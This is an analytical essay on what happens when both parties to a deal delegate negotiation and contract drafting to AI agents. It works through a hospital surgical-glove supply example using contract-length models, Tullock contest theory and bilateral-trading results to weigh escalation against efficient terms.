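# When both sides use AI agents to negotiate and draft contracts: escalation or efficient terms

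## Delegated negotiation and the two predictions about it

Delegated negotiation is bargaining through a representative. The party to the deal, or principal, sets the aim and lives with the result, while the representative, or agent, negotiates and often drafts the contract. Companies have long used lawyers, brokers and purchasing staff as agents. Some now use AI agents, which are systems built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to read and write language) that make offers, draft text or accept terms for a principal. When both parties do this, two AI agents bargain with each other, and people may see the contract only at the end, or not at all.

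Some economists and lawyers expect the agents to push each other towards longer contracts with more conditions and more deliberate vagueness, leaving both principals worse off. Others expect the agents to find terms that suit both sides, because they can bargain cheaply and patiently.

### What a principal hands over

An AI agent negotiates under a prompt, much as a human negotiator works under instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a study of AI agents that bargain over supply contracts, describes the prompt as the agent's mandate. Once a firm has given that mandate, the agent's offers, concessions and acceptances fix the terms. An agent that also drafts the contract chooses the wording and decides which future events get their own clauses. The firm can also set the agent's patience, so a firm that loses money with every week of delay can still prompt its agent to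 bargain as if waiting cost almost nothing.

The principal bears the consequences of what its agent agrees to, and it also has to tell the agent what it wants. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish two problems with this. The principal may be unable to state everything it wants, and the agent may misread what the principal does state. Both problems get worse as the principal cares about more things. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price soon, while someone buying one cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and much else. In this respect, drafting a contract seems more like buying a house than selling one.

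Many uses of AI in contracting stop well short of full delegation. A lawyer who asks a model for a clause and then rewrites it is using an aid, and the difference affects results. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. In one game an AI "Advisor" proposed trades and the player decided; in another a "Coach" commented on trades the player had drawn up; in a third a "Delegate" traded on the player's behalf. All three used the same model. Players preferred the Advisor (44%, against 19% for the Delegate), but only access to the Delegate significantly raised a group's total gains. With the other two, people changed, overrode or ignored offers that would have left the group better off. The game involved no drafting, so the result may not carry over to contracts, but it is a good reason not to infer the effects of full delegation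 from studies of lawyers who use AI as an aid.

It also matters how many sides have an agent. The owner of the only AI agent in a deal might gain at the other side's expense, although in the chip game the surplus of players who traded without help also rose, by 21.6%, when others used the Delegate. Once both sides have agents, any advantage may cancel out. Human lawyers offer a precedent. In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013) studied parties who could bring a lawyer to arbitration or go without one. Each party had a strong incentive to hire a lawyer, and in New Jersey nearly all eventually did, even though going without lawyers was cheaper and did not appear to change the outcomes. The parallel is loose because arbitration settles an existing dispute, whereas a deal can create something new. But a gain to one side when it alone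 has an agent does not show what happens under two-sided delegation, where AI agents represent both parties, as they did in Project Deal, an experimental market that the AI company Anthropic ran among its employees.

### A year of surgical gloves

Suppose a hospital needs 60,000 boxes of surgical gloves over the next year, 5,000 a month. A distributor in the same city will sell them at $12 a box. A supplier that ships gloves in by sea can deliver them at a cost to itself of $8 a box and has no other buyer.

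A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement. For the hospital that means gloves at $12, and for the supplier it means no sale. Any price between $8 and $12 is therefore better for both than no deal. The joint surplus, their combined gain over having no deal, is $4 a box, or $240,000 in total. The price only determines how they split it. At $9 the hospital gets $180,000 and the supplier $60,000, and at $11 these amounts are reversed.

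Now suppose there is one chance in ten that the port closes for a month. A simple draft sets the price at $10 and obliges the supplier to deliver 5,000 boxes every month, whatever happens. If the port closes, the supplier has to fly the gloves in, which adds $12 a box, or $60,000. Yet the distributor across town has gloves in its warehouse at $12, only $4 more than the supplier's own cost. Buying that month's gloves there would cost the pair an extra $20,000. (The boxes stuck at sea go towards a later month.)

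A contingency clause, which sets out what happens if a stated event occurs, can capture the difference. If the port closes for more than ten days, the hospital buys that month's gloves from the distributor, and the supplier pays whatever the distributor charges above the contract price. The hospital still pays $10 a box, and the supplier is $20,000 worse off than in a normal month instead of $60,000. With a one-in-ten chance of closure, the clause is worth $4,000 on average. If the supplier shares some of that by cutting the price two cents a box ($1,200 over the year), both parties do better than under the simple draft. Terms are efficient when no change can make one party better off without making the other worse off, so the simple draft is inefficient. If the lawyers charge more than $4,000 to negotiate the clause, though, the parties should leave it out.

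The simple draft does well on completeness, which is the share of possible future events for which a contract settles what each party must do. The phrase "whatever happens" covers port closures, fires and strikes without naming them. Scott and Triantis, in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, call a contract like this obligationally complete but informationally incomplete, because it always makes each party's duty clear but imposes the same duties in situations that call for different ones. AI agents seem to write this way. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had language models negotiate supply contracts. The contracts lacked contingency clauses, but their completeness averaged 93.8%.

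A contract term can be a rule, such as "more than ten days", which fixes the answer in advance, or a standard, such as "an unreasonable delay", which leaves the answer to later judgment. Scott and Triantis compare a duty to deliver a widget weighing ten pounds with a duty to deliver one of merchantable quality. In a lawsuit over the first, the court only has to find out what the widget weighed, but over the second it must decide what makes a widget merchantable before it can look at whether this one was. Rules therefore cost more at the front end, when the parties foresee events and write terms, and standards cost more at the back end, when somebody has to prove a breach. Because the back-end cost arises only if the event happens, and the parties may settle even then, a vague term can suit both sides and make a fuller contract cheaper to write.

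### Three things that can escalate

Escalation here means that each side adds text, conditions or vagueness in response to the other, which raises costs without a matching joint gain. It can involve the number of contingency clauses, the length of the contract, or strategic ambiguity, which is vagueness or silence that at least one party leaves in on purpose. These three can change independently. Here are four ways to deal with the port closure.

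| Term in the glove contract | Contingency clauses | Length | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier delivers 5,000 boxes a month, whatever happens | None | One line | None |
| If the port closes for more than ten days, hospital buys locally and supplier pays the difference | One | A few lines | Little |
| In any disruption, supplier makes "commercially reasonable efforts" to deliver | One, very broad | One line | High |
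| Separate terms for strikes, storms, closures "and similar events", each ending in "reasonable efforts" | Many | A page | High |

The third version might be an honest attempt to save on drafting costs, or it might be a tactic. Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, objects to the usual theory, in which the parties weigh front-end and back-end costs together as if they shared a budget. Thomas argues that in most negotiated deals each side looks for the wording that costs it least and withholds information, and that one side may want vague wording because it would have the advantage in a later dispute. A supplier who has heard rumours of a dock strike has good reason to propose "reasonable efforts" without mentioning the rumours, and the other side couldn't tell from the wording alone whether the motive was tactical or to save on drafting.

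The fourth version is both long and vague, and corporate lawyers often write clauses like it. A material adverse change clause lets a buyer out of an acquisition if the target company's business deteriorates badly before closing. *Designing Cost-Effective Litigation Through Contract Structure* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) uses this clause as an example of a standard and describes it as long and complex, yet surprisingly unclear about what would trigger it.

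A single contract can become more detailed in some parts and vaguer in others. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, the law professor Hoffman guesses that once customers use AI to fight over refunds and insurance claims, firms will make procedure stricter, with more notice deadlines and paperwork, and make the grounds for refusing a claim vaguer. A language model can readily produce reasons why a clear exclusion does not apply, but it has a harder time arguing about "reasonable wear and tear" when the customer does not have all the facts. Hoffman's guess is about contracts that firms write alone, and a hospital's agent could push back in a way that a tenant or policyholder cannot. One reader replied to Hoffman that extra detail can also backfire, because each added term can be challenged as ambiguous or as conflicting with another term.

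Length alone is therefore a poor measure. The second glove contract is longer than the first and worth $4,000 more to the two parties before drafting costs.

### The two predictions

The case for escalation is that legal advantage is relative. A clause protects the hospital only to the extent that the supplier's side failed to anticipate it. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that if both sides get better at drafting, each has to do more to end up in the same place. The hospital's agent adds ten grounds for cancelling, the supplier's agent answers with ten exceptions, and the hospital gets no more gloves than before. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point to another pressure from the choice of agent. A principal often does better with a representative who is less desperate to agree than the principal is.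 Human negotiators are only so stubborn, but a principal can in theory set an AI agent's preferences much more freely. If both principals choose stubborn agents, they may lose part of the surplus they were fighting over. Both sides also face pressure to buy stronger agents and use them more. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, note early evidence that more capable assistants win better deals for their users, and they think it plausible that people will want negotiation to get faster and faster, much as share trading did.

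The case for convergence is that many deals fall short of efficient terms because people run out of time. Learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking compliance all cost money, and Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could do these tasks at very low cost. An agent is limited by computing power, so it can start early, run many negotiations at once and keep going long after a person would have settled. This matters most when the parties are negotiating more than price. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which introduces a test of agents that write contracts with each other, contrasts splitting a single resource, which is zero-sum, with bargaining over several, which leaves room for deals that are good for everyone. Bargaining over the glove price alone is zero-sum. Trading the port clause for two cents off the price could benefit both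 sides, but a purchasing officer with forty other contracts to renew might never get round to it. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question, because agents can misread their principals and easily produced messages can overwhelm whoever receives them.

A good test needs an estimate of the joint surplus in addition to the contracts, and it needs to compare deals where both sides use agents with deals where only one side or neither does. The evidence would favor escalation if each side kept adding clauses in response to the other's, while the costs of bargaining and later disputes rose and the joint surplus stayed flat. That evidence would be especially strong if a better agent helped its owner only until the other side got the same one. The evidence would favor convergence if terms moved closer to efficient ones, both parties did better than their outside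 options, and new clauses came in exchange for something, as the port clause did. Under convergence, the contract could get longer or shorter.

Gaps in contracts and plain mistakes by the agents support neither prediction, though both look relevant. Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, points out that AI makes it cheaper to fill the gaps in a contract and also cheaper to go to court over them, which weakens the reason to fill them. If contracts become less complete, the parties may simply be saving money. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. Better models can fix such mistakes, but if legal advantage is relative, better models on both sides will not stop escalation and may make it worse.

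## Theory of contract length: what cheaper drafting does to the number of clauses

A clause is worth adding to a contract when the parties expect it to save them more than it costs. Economists call this a marginal rule because the parties apply it to each additional clause. They pay the cost up front but get the saving only if the event the clause covers happens, so they have to multiply the saving by the probability of that event.

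Suppose the hospital and its glove supplier have already agreed what to do if the port closes for a month, and their lawyers now ask about a closure that lasts a whole season, which has a 2% chance of happening. Without a clause, it would lead to a dispute that costs the two sides $50,000 between them, so the clause is worth 2% of $50,000, or $1,000. The parties should leave it out if it takes $3,000 of lawyers' time to write, but include it if AI agents can write it for $100. But AI can also make disputes cheaper. If the same dispute costs only $4,000, the clause is worth $80, and the parties should leave it out because that is less than the $100 it costs to write.

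The contract as a whole still changes, though. A clause is worth writing if the chance of the dispute is higher than the cost of writing the clause divided by the cost of the dispute. If all clauses cost the same to write and all disputes cost the same, the thresholds would be as follows.

| | Writing a clause | Dispute | A clause pays if the event's chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers do everything | $3,000 | $50,000 | 6% |
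| AI drafts | $100 | $50,000 | 0.2% |
| AI drafts and argues | $100 | $4,000 | 2.5% |

The season-long closure just misses the last threshold, but an event with a 4% chance would get a clause that the lawyers would have left out. The contract therefore still grows, but much less than if only drafting had become cheaper. Each new clause saves the two parties more than it costs them, so this kind of growth is not escalation.

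### Cheaper drafting against cheaper disputes

The port closure is an instance of a more general model. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law* (published in *Kyklos* in 2026), imagines Quincy, who wants to buy a used van. Quincy can pay a lawyer now to settle who replaces the battery if it dies within a month, or he can save the money and hire a trial lawyer if something goes wrong. He fills the most important gaps in the contract first, so filling each further gap saves him less. Later gaps are also harder to foresee and put into words, so each costs more to fill. He stops when filling the next gap would cost as much as it saves.

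AI pushes that stopping point in both directions. Cheaper drafting leads Quincy to fill more gaps (Thompson's "contracting effect"), but cheaper trial lawyers lead him to fill fewer (the "litigation effect"). Because AI lowers both costs, contracts in the model could become more or less complete.

Thompson offers two ways to predict the outcome in a particular market. In the 2024 paper, Thompson treats the two effects as about equal in size and looks at how quickly costs and savings change from one gap to the next. On a large construction project almost any delay is expensive, so the savings stay high across many gaps and cheaper drafting makes the contract much fuller. With simple, uniform goods, the last gap costs hardly more to fill than the first, so a small drop in the savings can make many clauses not worth writing. Thompson therefore expects fuller contracts in commercial property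 and infrastructure, and thinner ones in commodity trading and mass consumer goods. Repeat business also reduces the value of extra clauses, because the parties can sort out problems informally. On this reasoning, contracts for surgical gloves should get thinner, because the gloves are uniform and hospitals reorder them every year.

Thompson's later *Hyperlaw* essay uses a simpler test, which compares the percentage falls in drafting costs and dispute costs. In the port example, drafting costs fall by 97% and dispute costs by 92%, so the contract should get fuller, as it does in the table. The two tests can give different answers. If AI cut both costs by the same percentage for every clause, the same clauses would be worth including as before, whether the contract was for gloves or for a bridge. The percentage test seems safer because it doesn't depend on guesses about how costs change from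 gap to gap, but it needs good figures for both costs.

Those figures depend heavily on how much of the work the parties delegate. Thompson cites a study in which AI raised law students' productivity on legal tasks by as much as 130%. A lawyer who gets 2.3 times as much done could write the $3,000 clause for about $1,300, which is still more than the $1,000 it saves. The parties would include the clause only once agents do most of the drafting and negotiating. Thompson doubts that AI will greatly reduce the cost of finding out what happened in a dispute or of enforcing a right. A dispute over a closed port, for example, may depend on warehouse records and witnesses. If that keeps the cost of the dispute above $5,000, the parties would still include the $100 clause.

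Thompson also expects fewer disputes to settle. Suppose the hospital sues the supplier for $200,000 over a bad batch of gloves. The hospital puts its chance of winning at 60%, the supplier puts it at 40%, and a trial would cost each side $40,000. The hospital expects to net $80,000, so it will accept any offer above that. The supplier expects to lose $120,000 including costs, so it will pay any amount below that. They can settle anywhere between the two figures. If AI cuts the cost of a trial to $10,000 a side, the hospital will want at least $110,000 but the supplier will pay at most $90,000, so they will go to court.

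In general, the parties can settle only if their combined trial costs are at least as large as the sum at stake multiplied by the gap between their two estimates. Here that product is $40,000, so they can settle if a trial would cost them $80,000 in total, but not if it would cost $20,000. Two parties with the same estimate can always settle. Thompson mentions that AI may also predict verdicts and so change how optimistic each side is. If both sides' agents assess the case alike, they could bring the two estimates together and let the parties settle even when trials are cheap.

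The direction of the litigation effect is less certain than it appears in the port example, partly because fewer disputes settle when litigation is cheaper. Thompson assumes that settling is free, so the pair paid no legal fees over the bad batch when high prices led them to settle. At the new, lower prices they litigate and pay $20,000, which makes a clause that would have prevented the dispute more valuable. Hoffman describes, but doubts, a similar view, that AI-assisted disputing makes ambiguity more expensive and so speeds up the move to fuller contracts. Thompson suggests that courts could respond to a flood of cases by raising filing fees or making it harder to sue, which would also make preventing disputes more worthwhile.

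### Why cheap drafting still leaves gaps

*Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) shows why contracts need not grow to cover everything as the cost of writing them falls, as long as that cost stays above zero. It models a buyer who offers a contractor a menu of effort levels, each with its own payment. The contractor knows how productive it is, but the buyer does not. To enforce a level, the buyer must be able to prove that the contractor did something else, so the buyer has to choose which levels the contract will distinguish from each other.

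The buyer pays to distinguish between levels at two stages. The front-end cost is for foreseeing and writing for every pair of levels the contract distinguishes, and the buyer pays it whatever the contractor later does. The back-end cost is for proof, and the buyer pays it only for the level the contractor delivers. Corrao and colleagues find that even a tiny front-end cost makes the best contract coarse, meaning that it has a finite number of levels and lumps together everything in between. They find that back-end costs alone don't have this effect, even when they are large.

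Car rental shows what a coarse contract looks like. Corrao and colleagues cite Europcar's British terms for a dent in the front bumper of a small car: nothing below 2 cm, £542 up to 5 cm, £694 up to 15 cm and £738 beyond that. The company could have set a separate fee for every millimetre. To see why it might not want to, consider what happens when a contract splits one band into two:

- The benefit shrinks with the cube of the band's width. A narrower band contains fewer cases, in proportion to its width. Each case also gains less from a closer fit, in proportion to the width squared, because the old bands already put it near the right level.
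- The cost shrinks only with the square of the width. The contract now has to distinguish every level in the lower half of the band from every level in the upper half, and the number of such pairs depends on the width squared.

Suppose splitting a band 10 units wide brings in $8,000 and costs $2,000. Splitting a band 5 units wide brings in $1,000 and costs $500. At 2.5 units, both figures are $125, and for anything narrower the cost exceeds the benefit. A lower cost per pair reduces this break-even width but cannot eliminate it. If AI cut that cost by 90%, the break-even width would fall from 2.5 units to 0.25.

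Corrao and colleagues work out the number of levels for a simple procurement contract. It is a whole number less than one away from

1 + β² / (12ακ)

where κ is the front-end cost of distinguishing two levels, α reflects how much contractors differ in productivity, and β is how quickly extra effort gets harder. With α and β at 1 and κ at 1/32, the buyer offers four levels. If κ fell thirtyfold, as the drafting cost did in the port example, the buyer would offer 81. That is a far longer contract, but it still lumps together everything between one level and the next. The growth would also come in jumps. A small fall in κ changes nothing until it justifies a fifth level, and then the buyer has to move the other levels too, because the best ones are evenly spaced.

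The formula does not include the value of the work to the buyer. A more valuable project makes every level of effort worth more, but it doesn't make distinguishing neighbouring levels more useful. Corrao and colleagues use this to explain why billion-dollar contracts still contain phrases like "best efforts". The formula also leaves out back-end costs. Proving that the contractor fell short of a given level costs the same however many levels the menu has, so this cost works like an extra production cost. It lowers what the buyer pays for each level but gives the buyer no reason to offer fewer levels.

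This result is compatible with Thompson's, in which cheaper disputes make contracts thinner, because the two models define the cost of a dispute differently. In Thompson's model, a court fills gaps in the contract, so the cost of going to court is a reason not to leave them. In Corrao and colleagues' model, nobody fills gaps afterwards, and the cost is that of enforcing a term already in the contract. Real lawsuits involve both, so cheaper litigation should make contracts thinner only to the extent that courts are filling gaps.

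The result applies only partly to the glove contract. In the model, the contingencies are levels of performance that the contractor chooses, rather than outside events like a port closure. One party also writes the whole menu, so the model does not cover what happens when two drafters respond to each other.

### Searching for trouble

In the port example the two sides counted their costs and savings together, as if they were one firm. In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (2008) instead assumes that each side pursues its own interest, and finds that contracts can then be too complete. He is less concerned with the cost of writing clauses ("ink costs", a phrase he takes from the economist Benjamin Klein) than with search costs, the effort of thinking through what a contract implies.

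Tirole starts with a buyer and a seller who have a standard contract available, which may not suit the buyer. If the buyer discovers the flaw before signing, they write a better contract. If the flaw appears later, they can still fix it, but the buyer has to pay the seller to cooperate.

Suppose there is one chance in five that the hospital's new hand sanitiser will dissolve the standard gloves. Living with the problem would cost the hospital $60,000. Changing the material after signing costs $5,000 more than ordering the right gloves at the start, so the change is worth $55,000 to the hospital and the supplier together. If they bargain as equals, the supplier gets half of that. Late discovery therefore costs the two together $5,000, but it costs the hospital $32,500, because $27,500 goes to the supplier. Both sides know about the risk when they sign, so the hospital gets some of this back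 through a lower price, but not nearly all. It will therefore keep searching for flaws long after further searching costs the two together more than it saves them.

The supplier may know about the sanitiser and keep quiet. Tirole shows that, under the same condition that makes the buyer search too much, a seller who finds the flaw does better by staying silent. Each side therefore tends to look for bad news for itself. Inviting several suppliers to compete does not reduce the hospital's search, because the problem arises only after it has signed with one of them. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (*Satisficing Contracts*, 2010) likewise find that conflict between the parties tends to make contracts more complete than is best for their joint payoff.

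Tirole treats intelligence and experience as a lower cost of search, and finds that a more intelligent buyer uncovers more flaws. Software that lowers the cost of search should therefore lead to more clauses. Whether this leaves the buyer and seller worse off overall depends on how far the cost falls. The table below uses an invented cost curve, in which the cost of searching rises with the square of the chance of finding the flaw, and assumes that the hospital searches as much as is best for itself. Figures are rounded.

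| Cost of a search certain to find the flaw | Chance the hospital chooses | Hospital spends | Pair saves on average | Net effect for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 50% | $1,500 | $500 | −$1,000 |
| $3,000 | 100% | $3,000 | $1,000 | −$2,000 |
| $300 | 100% | $300 | $1,000 | +$700 |

Halving the price of search doubles the loss because the hospital buys much more search. At a twentieth of the original price, the loss becomes a gain. The hospital still searches mainly to protect its share, but the search now costs less than the two parties together save by getting the gloves right. Tirole's argument therefore applies fully when search is only moderately cheap, but loses most of its force when search costs almost nothing.

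Some of the cost will probably not fall that far. An agent that has read every published glove specification may still not know which sanitiser the hospital bought last month unless someone on the staff tells it, and staff time stays expensive. The table also covers only the case where one side searches. When two agents search against each other, they are in a contest, and the predictions of contest models are less reassuring about what happens as effort gets cheaper.

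### Clauses as ammunition

In *More Is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart assume that clauses cost nothing to write and still find that parties can do better by leaving one out. A clause that sets terms for one event gives the parties a point of comparison when something else happens, and each side will pick the comparison that suits it.

Their numerical example fits the glove contract well enough. Suppose the hospital normally takes delivery by sea but sometimes needs a rush delivery. Figures are in thousands of dollars.

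| Event | Worth to hospital | Cost to supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Short port closure | 10 | 6 |
| Long port closure | 12 | 8 |
| Epidemic | 50 | 40 |

Suppose both sides think it fair to split any gain equally. If the contract provides only for delivery by sea and an epidemic breaks out, they quickly agree on 45. If the contract also sets the price of a rush delivery at 9 "if the port closes", that clause gives them a reason to disagree about the epidemic. The supplier points to the short closure, in which the clause would have given it a profit of 3. It wants the same profit plus half of the extra gain, so it asks for 46. The hospital points to the long closure, in which the supplier would have made only 1, and the same reasoning leads it to offer 44.

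Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart assume that a party who gets less than it feels entitled to becomes aggrieved and does its job to the letter but not in the spirit, which hurts the other side. The damage from the quarrel grows with the gap between the two claims. The parties have to weigh this damage against what the clause saves when the port does close.

Two conditions limit the argument. First, the clause has to cover events that differ from each other. If short and long closures had separate clauses, each priced to split the gain equally, neither side could find a more favourable comparison. The exception is that even a precise clause can make things worse if it covers an event with a large gain and the parties later argue about one with a small gain. Second, the parties have to be fairly reasonable to begin with. If each would claim nearly the whole gain anyway, an extra comparison adds almost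 nothing to the quarrel, and the parties should write down whatever they can.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart already assume that drafting costs nothing, so cheaper drafting doesn't weaken their result. AI agents do weaken it by making precision easier, because an agent could easily replace "if the port closes" with a dozen narrower events, provided that somebody can later check which one occurred. The grievance seems to be the part of the argument most likely to fail with AI agents, since software has no need to resent a price, and two agents that agree on both the fair split and the right comparison would have nothing to argue about. But people at the supplier still pack the gloves, and they may resent a bad deal whoever negotiated it. Principals can also tell their agents to claim as much as possible, which would make disagreements worse, though by Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's logic that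 would be a reason to write more clauses.

An added clause can cause a dispute even when neither side feels wronged. Suppose a contract excuses the supplier if the port closes, and then a canal closes instead. The supplier can argue that the events are alike, so it should be excused as well, while the hospital can argue that the parties named only the port. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart give an abstract example of this kind, and they think a court would probably use a clause about one event to decide a case about another. They suggest this as one reason why companies write material adverse change clauses in general terms instead of listing the changes that count. An agent can search a long contract for such comparisons in seconds, and it is less likely than a tired lawyer to miss the best one.

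## Theory of contests and bargaining: when two better agents cancel out

If the hospital's agent finds a useful comparison in the contract, the supplier's agent can look for one that cancels it. Economists model this rivalry as a contest, in which each side spends money to win a larger share of a prize. In the best-known version, named the Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending.

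Suppose $100,000 of the value of the glove deal depends on how the contract words late deliveries, returns and price rises, and that effort means pages. If the hospital's side writes x1 pages and the supplier's side x2, the hospital gets this share of the disputed value V:

x1 / (x1 + x2)

Each page costs c. One more page from the hospital is worth V·x2/(x1 + x2)² to it, a figure that shrinks as the hospital adds pages, so the hospital stops when the figure has fallen to c. The supplier does the same. If both pay the same cost per page, both write the same number of pages x, and the stopping condition becomes V/(4x) = c, or

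x = V / (4c)

Each side therefore spends V/4, whatever a page costs. With lawyers at $500 a page, each side writes 50 pages and spends $25,000. With AI agents at $5 a page, each writes 5,000 pages and still spends $25,000. In both cases they split the $100,000 equally, as they could have done without writing anything.

If the costs differ, side 1's share is c2/(c1 + c2), which comes from dividing one side's stopping condition by the other's. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the equilibrium for any number of contestants, and its formula reduces to this one for two. The table shows what happens when the hospital gets an AI agent first.

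| Cost per page (hospital / supplier) | Pages | Hospital's share | Each side spends | Hospital nets | Supplier nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 / $500 | 50 / 50 | 50% | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| $5 / $500 | 196 / 2 | 99% | $980 | $98,030 | $10 |
| $5 / $5 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 50% | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The hospital gains $73,000 by being the only one with an agent, and the supplier then gains almost $25,000 by getting its own. Once both have agents, neither is better off than it was with lawyers. If the agents also cost $3,000 each to set up, both sides are $3,000 worse off, but neither would give up its agent while the other kept one. Combined costs are by far the lowest in the middle row, because the supplier has almost stopped fighting. A trial in which only one side has an agent could therefore find lower costs and a large gain for that side, but both would disappear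 once the other side got an agent too.

Better writing cancels out in the same way as cheaper writing. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) uses a more general form, in which x pages have an effect of a·x^r, where a measures how much a page achieves. If a new model doubles a for both sides, the doubling cancels out of the ratio, and pages, spending and shares all stay the same. The result also changes little if negotiators exchange drafts in turn, as they usually do. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that a two-player Tullock contest has the same outcome whether the players move together or one after the other, which is easy to confirm when their costs are equal.

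In the model, costs neither fall nor rise. The contract gets a hundred times longer, but the two sides waste exactly as much as before. Whether they end up worse off depends on factors the basic model leaves out.

### What could break the tie

One of these is diminishing returns, since the fortieth page on late deliveries probably achieves less than the first. If r is 1/2, so that four times as many pages have only twice the effect, each side spends $12,500 instead of $25,000. The price of a page still makes no difference to spending, but an agent that only one side has is worth less. A hundredfold cost advantage now gives the hospital odds of 10 to 1 (the square root of 100), or 91% of the prize instead of 99%. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) has the same square root in a model of races where each extra unit of effort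 costs more than the last.

Spending stays constant because of the assumption that only the ratio of pages matters, so that 5,000 pages against 2,500 is worth no more than 50 against 25. If the size of the lead matters instead, cheaper effort can raise spending. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) models many contestants competing for a fixed number of prizes, where the result depends on effort plus luck. When costs rise with the square of effort, halving the cost parameter doubles what each contestant spends. Contracts may work partly this way, since a court can decide a case on one exception that the other side failed to answer, however long the rest of the document is.

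Each side may also need a person to read every page the other side writes. If reading costs $10 a page, it adds $500 to each side's costs when lawyers draft and $50,000 when agents do. With agents, each side ends up $25,000 worse off than if it had given up the whole disputed amount without a fight. The reading cost doesn't restrain the writer, because the other side pays it. This is full escalation, and it comes from the cost of human reading, which AI has not reduced.

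A limit on length would reverse the result. If both sides could write only 50 pages, drafting would cost each of them $250 and reading $500, so each would keep $49,250 of its $50,000. Curl and colleagues point out that courts already cap the length of filings. In deals, they expect the limit to be the time people need to understand what they are signing. They acknowledge that this limit would disappear if people stopped reading, as most already have with privacy policies. Two agents could read 10,000 pages for very little money, but nobody at the hospital would know what it had agreed to.

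The model also treats the prize as fixed, which suits a lawsuit better than a deal. Curl and colleagues consider deal-making less adversarial than litigation because the lawyers work before any dispute exists and have more chances to add value. In the glove deal, the joint surplus is $240,000, so a $50,000 fight over wording uses up about a fifth of it. A two-page port clause worth $4,000 costs $1,000 if lawyers write it and $10 if agents do. If the fight costs the same either way, cheaper drafting leaves the two sides better off overall because they get more clauses like that one. The optimistic and pessimistic predictions can therefore both be partly right about the same contract.

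Finally, either party can walk away from a deal, unlike a defendant in a lawsuit. The hospital could refuse to negotiate beyond a standard form, or buy from the distributor. This limits the waste, since nobody knowingly signs a deal that costs more to negotiate than it brings in. But the waste could still use up the whole surplus, and a party may discover how expensive the negotiation is only after paying for most of it.

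### Why skilled bargainers leave gains behind

Even agents that wrote no unnecessary text could miss good deals, because each side knows things that the other does not. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only what an item is worth to themselves, and neither can be sure that it is worth more to the buyer. Each acts in its own interest and can refuse to take part, and neither gets an outside subsidy. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can then guarantee a sale every time one would benefit both sides.

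Each side gains by misstating its figure in its own favor. A procedure could remove that incentive only by giving each side the entire gain from the trade, since a side that already gets everything can't get more by lying. Those payouts would total twice what the trade produces, so an outsider would have to supply the other half.

A simple game studied by the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson shows how much gets lost. The seller's cost and the buyer's value each lie somewhere between $0 and $1,000, with every figure equally likely. Both sides submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) describes an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus $250, and the buyer bids two-thirds of its value plus $83.

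A seller with a cost of $300 therefore asks for $450. A buyer who values the item at $600 bids $483, and they trade at about $467. A buyer who values it at $500 bids only $417, so a trade worth $200 does not happen. The two trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $250, a quarter of the range. Although 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, the rest capture about 84% of the possible gains, because the failed trades are the ones with the smallest gains.

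Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other set of rules does better in this example. Their proof already assumes bargainers who make no mistakes, so better agents can't raise the 84%, though they can easily fall below it. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* says that the game has many equilibria of widely differing efficiency. In the eight experiments it reports, human players still captured a large part of the gains and behaved roughly as the formulas above predict.

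Reaching 84% also requires both sides to walk away in 7 cases out of 32, even though their two prices show that a small gain exists. If they kept talking, each would have less reason to make a serious offer the first time. Software may be better than people at sticking to this rule, but a purchasing manager who sees a missed $200 gain will be tempted to restart the agent.

The theorem does not cover every deal. If both sides know a gain exists, they can agree on any price between the highest possible cost and the lowest possible value, and neither needs to reveal anything. The hospital and its glove supplier are in this position if both know that shipped gloves always cost less than the distributor's. Ausubel and colleagues add that uncertainty about the other side's patience is harmless in this respect when the values are known. Even so, the hospital and supplier may not know whether a clause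 is worth more to one than it costs the other. Each clause is then like a small trade of its own, and they may leave out some that would have benefited both. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026), which studies deals over several assets at once, treats the theorem as the starting point for negotiations over patent portfolios and labour contracts as well.

Losses can be larger when one side's information affects what the deal is worth to the other. Suppose a used machine is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $10,000 to its owner, who knows the figure, and is worth 50% more to the buyer, who doesn't. If the buyer offers $6,000, only owners who value their machines at less than that accept. Those machines are worth $3,000 on average to their owners and $4,500 to the buyer, who therefore loses $1,500 on average. The buyer would expect a loss at any other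 price too, so no machine is sold, even though a sale at the right price would benefit both sides. A hospital negotiating a delivery clause faces this problem when the supplier knows about a coming dock strike and the hospital doesn't.

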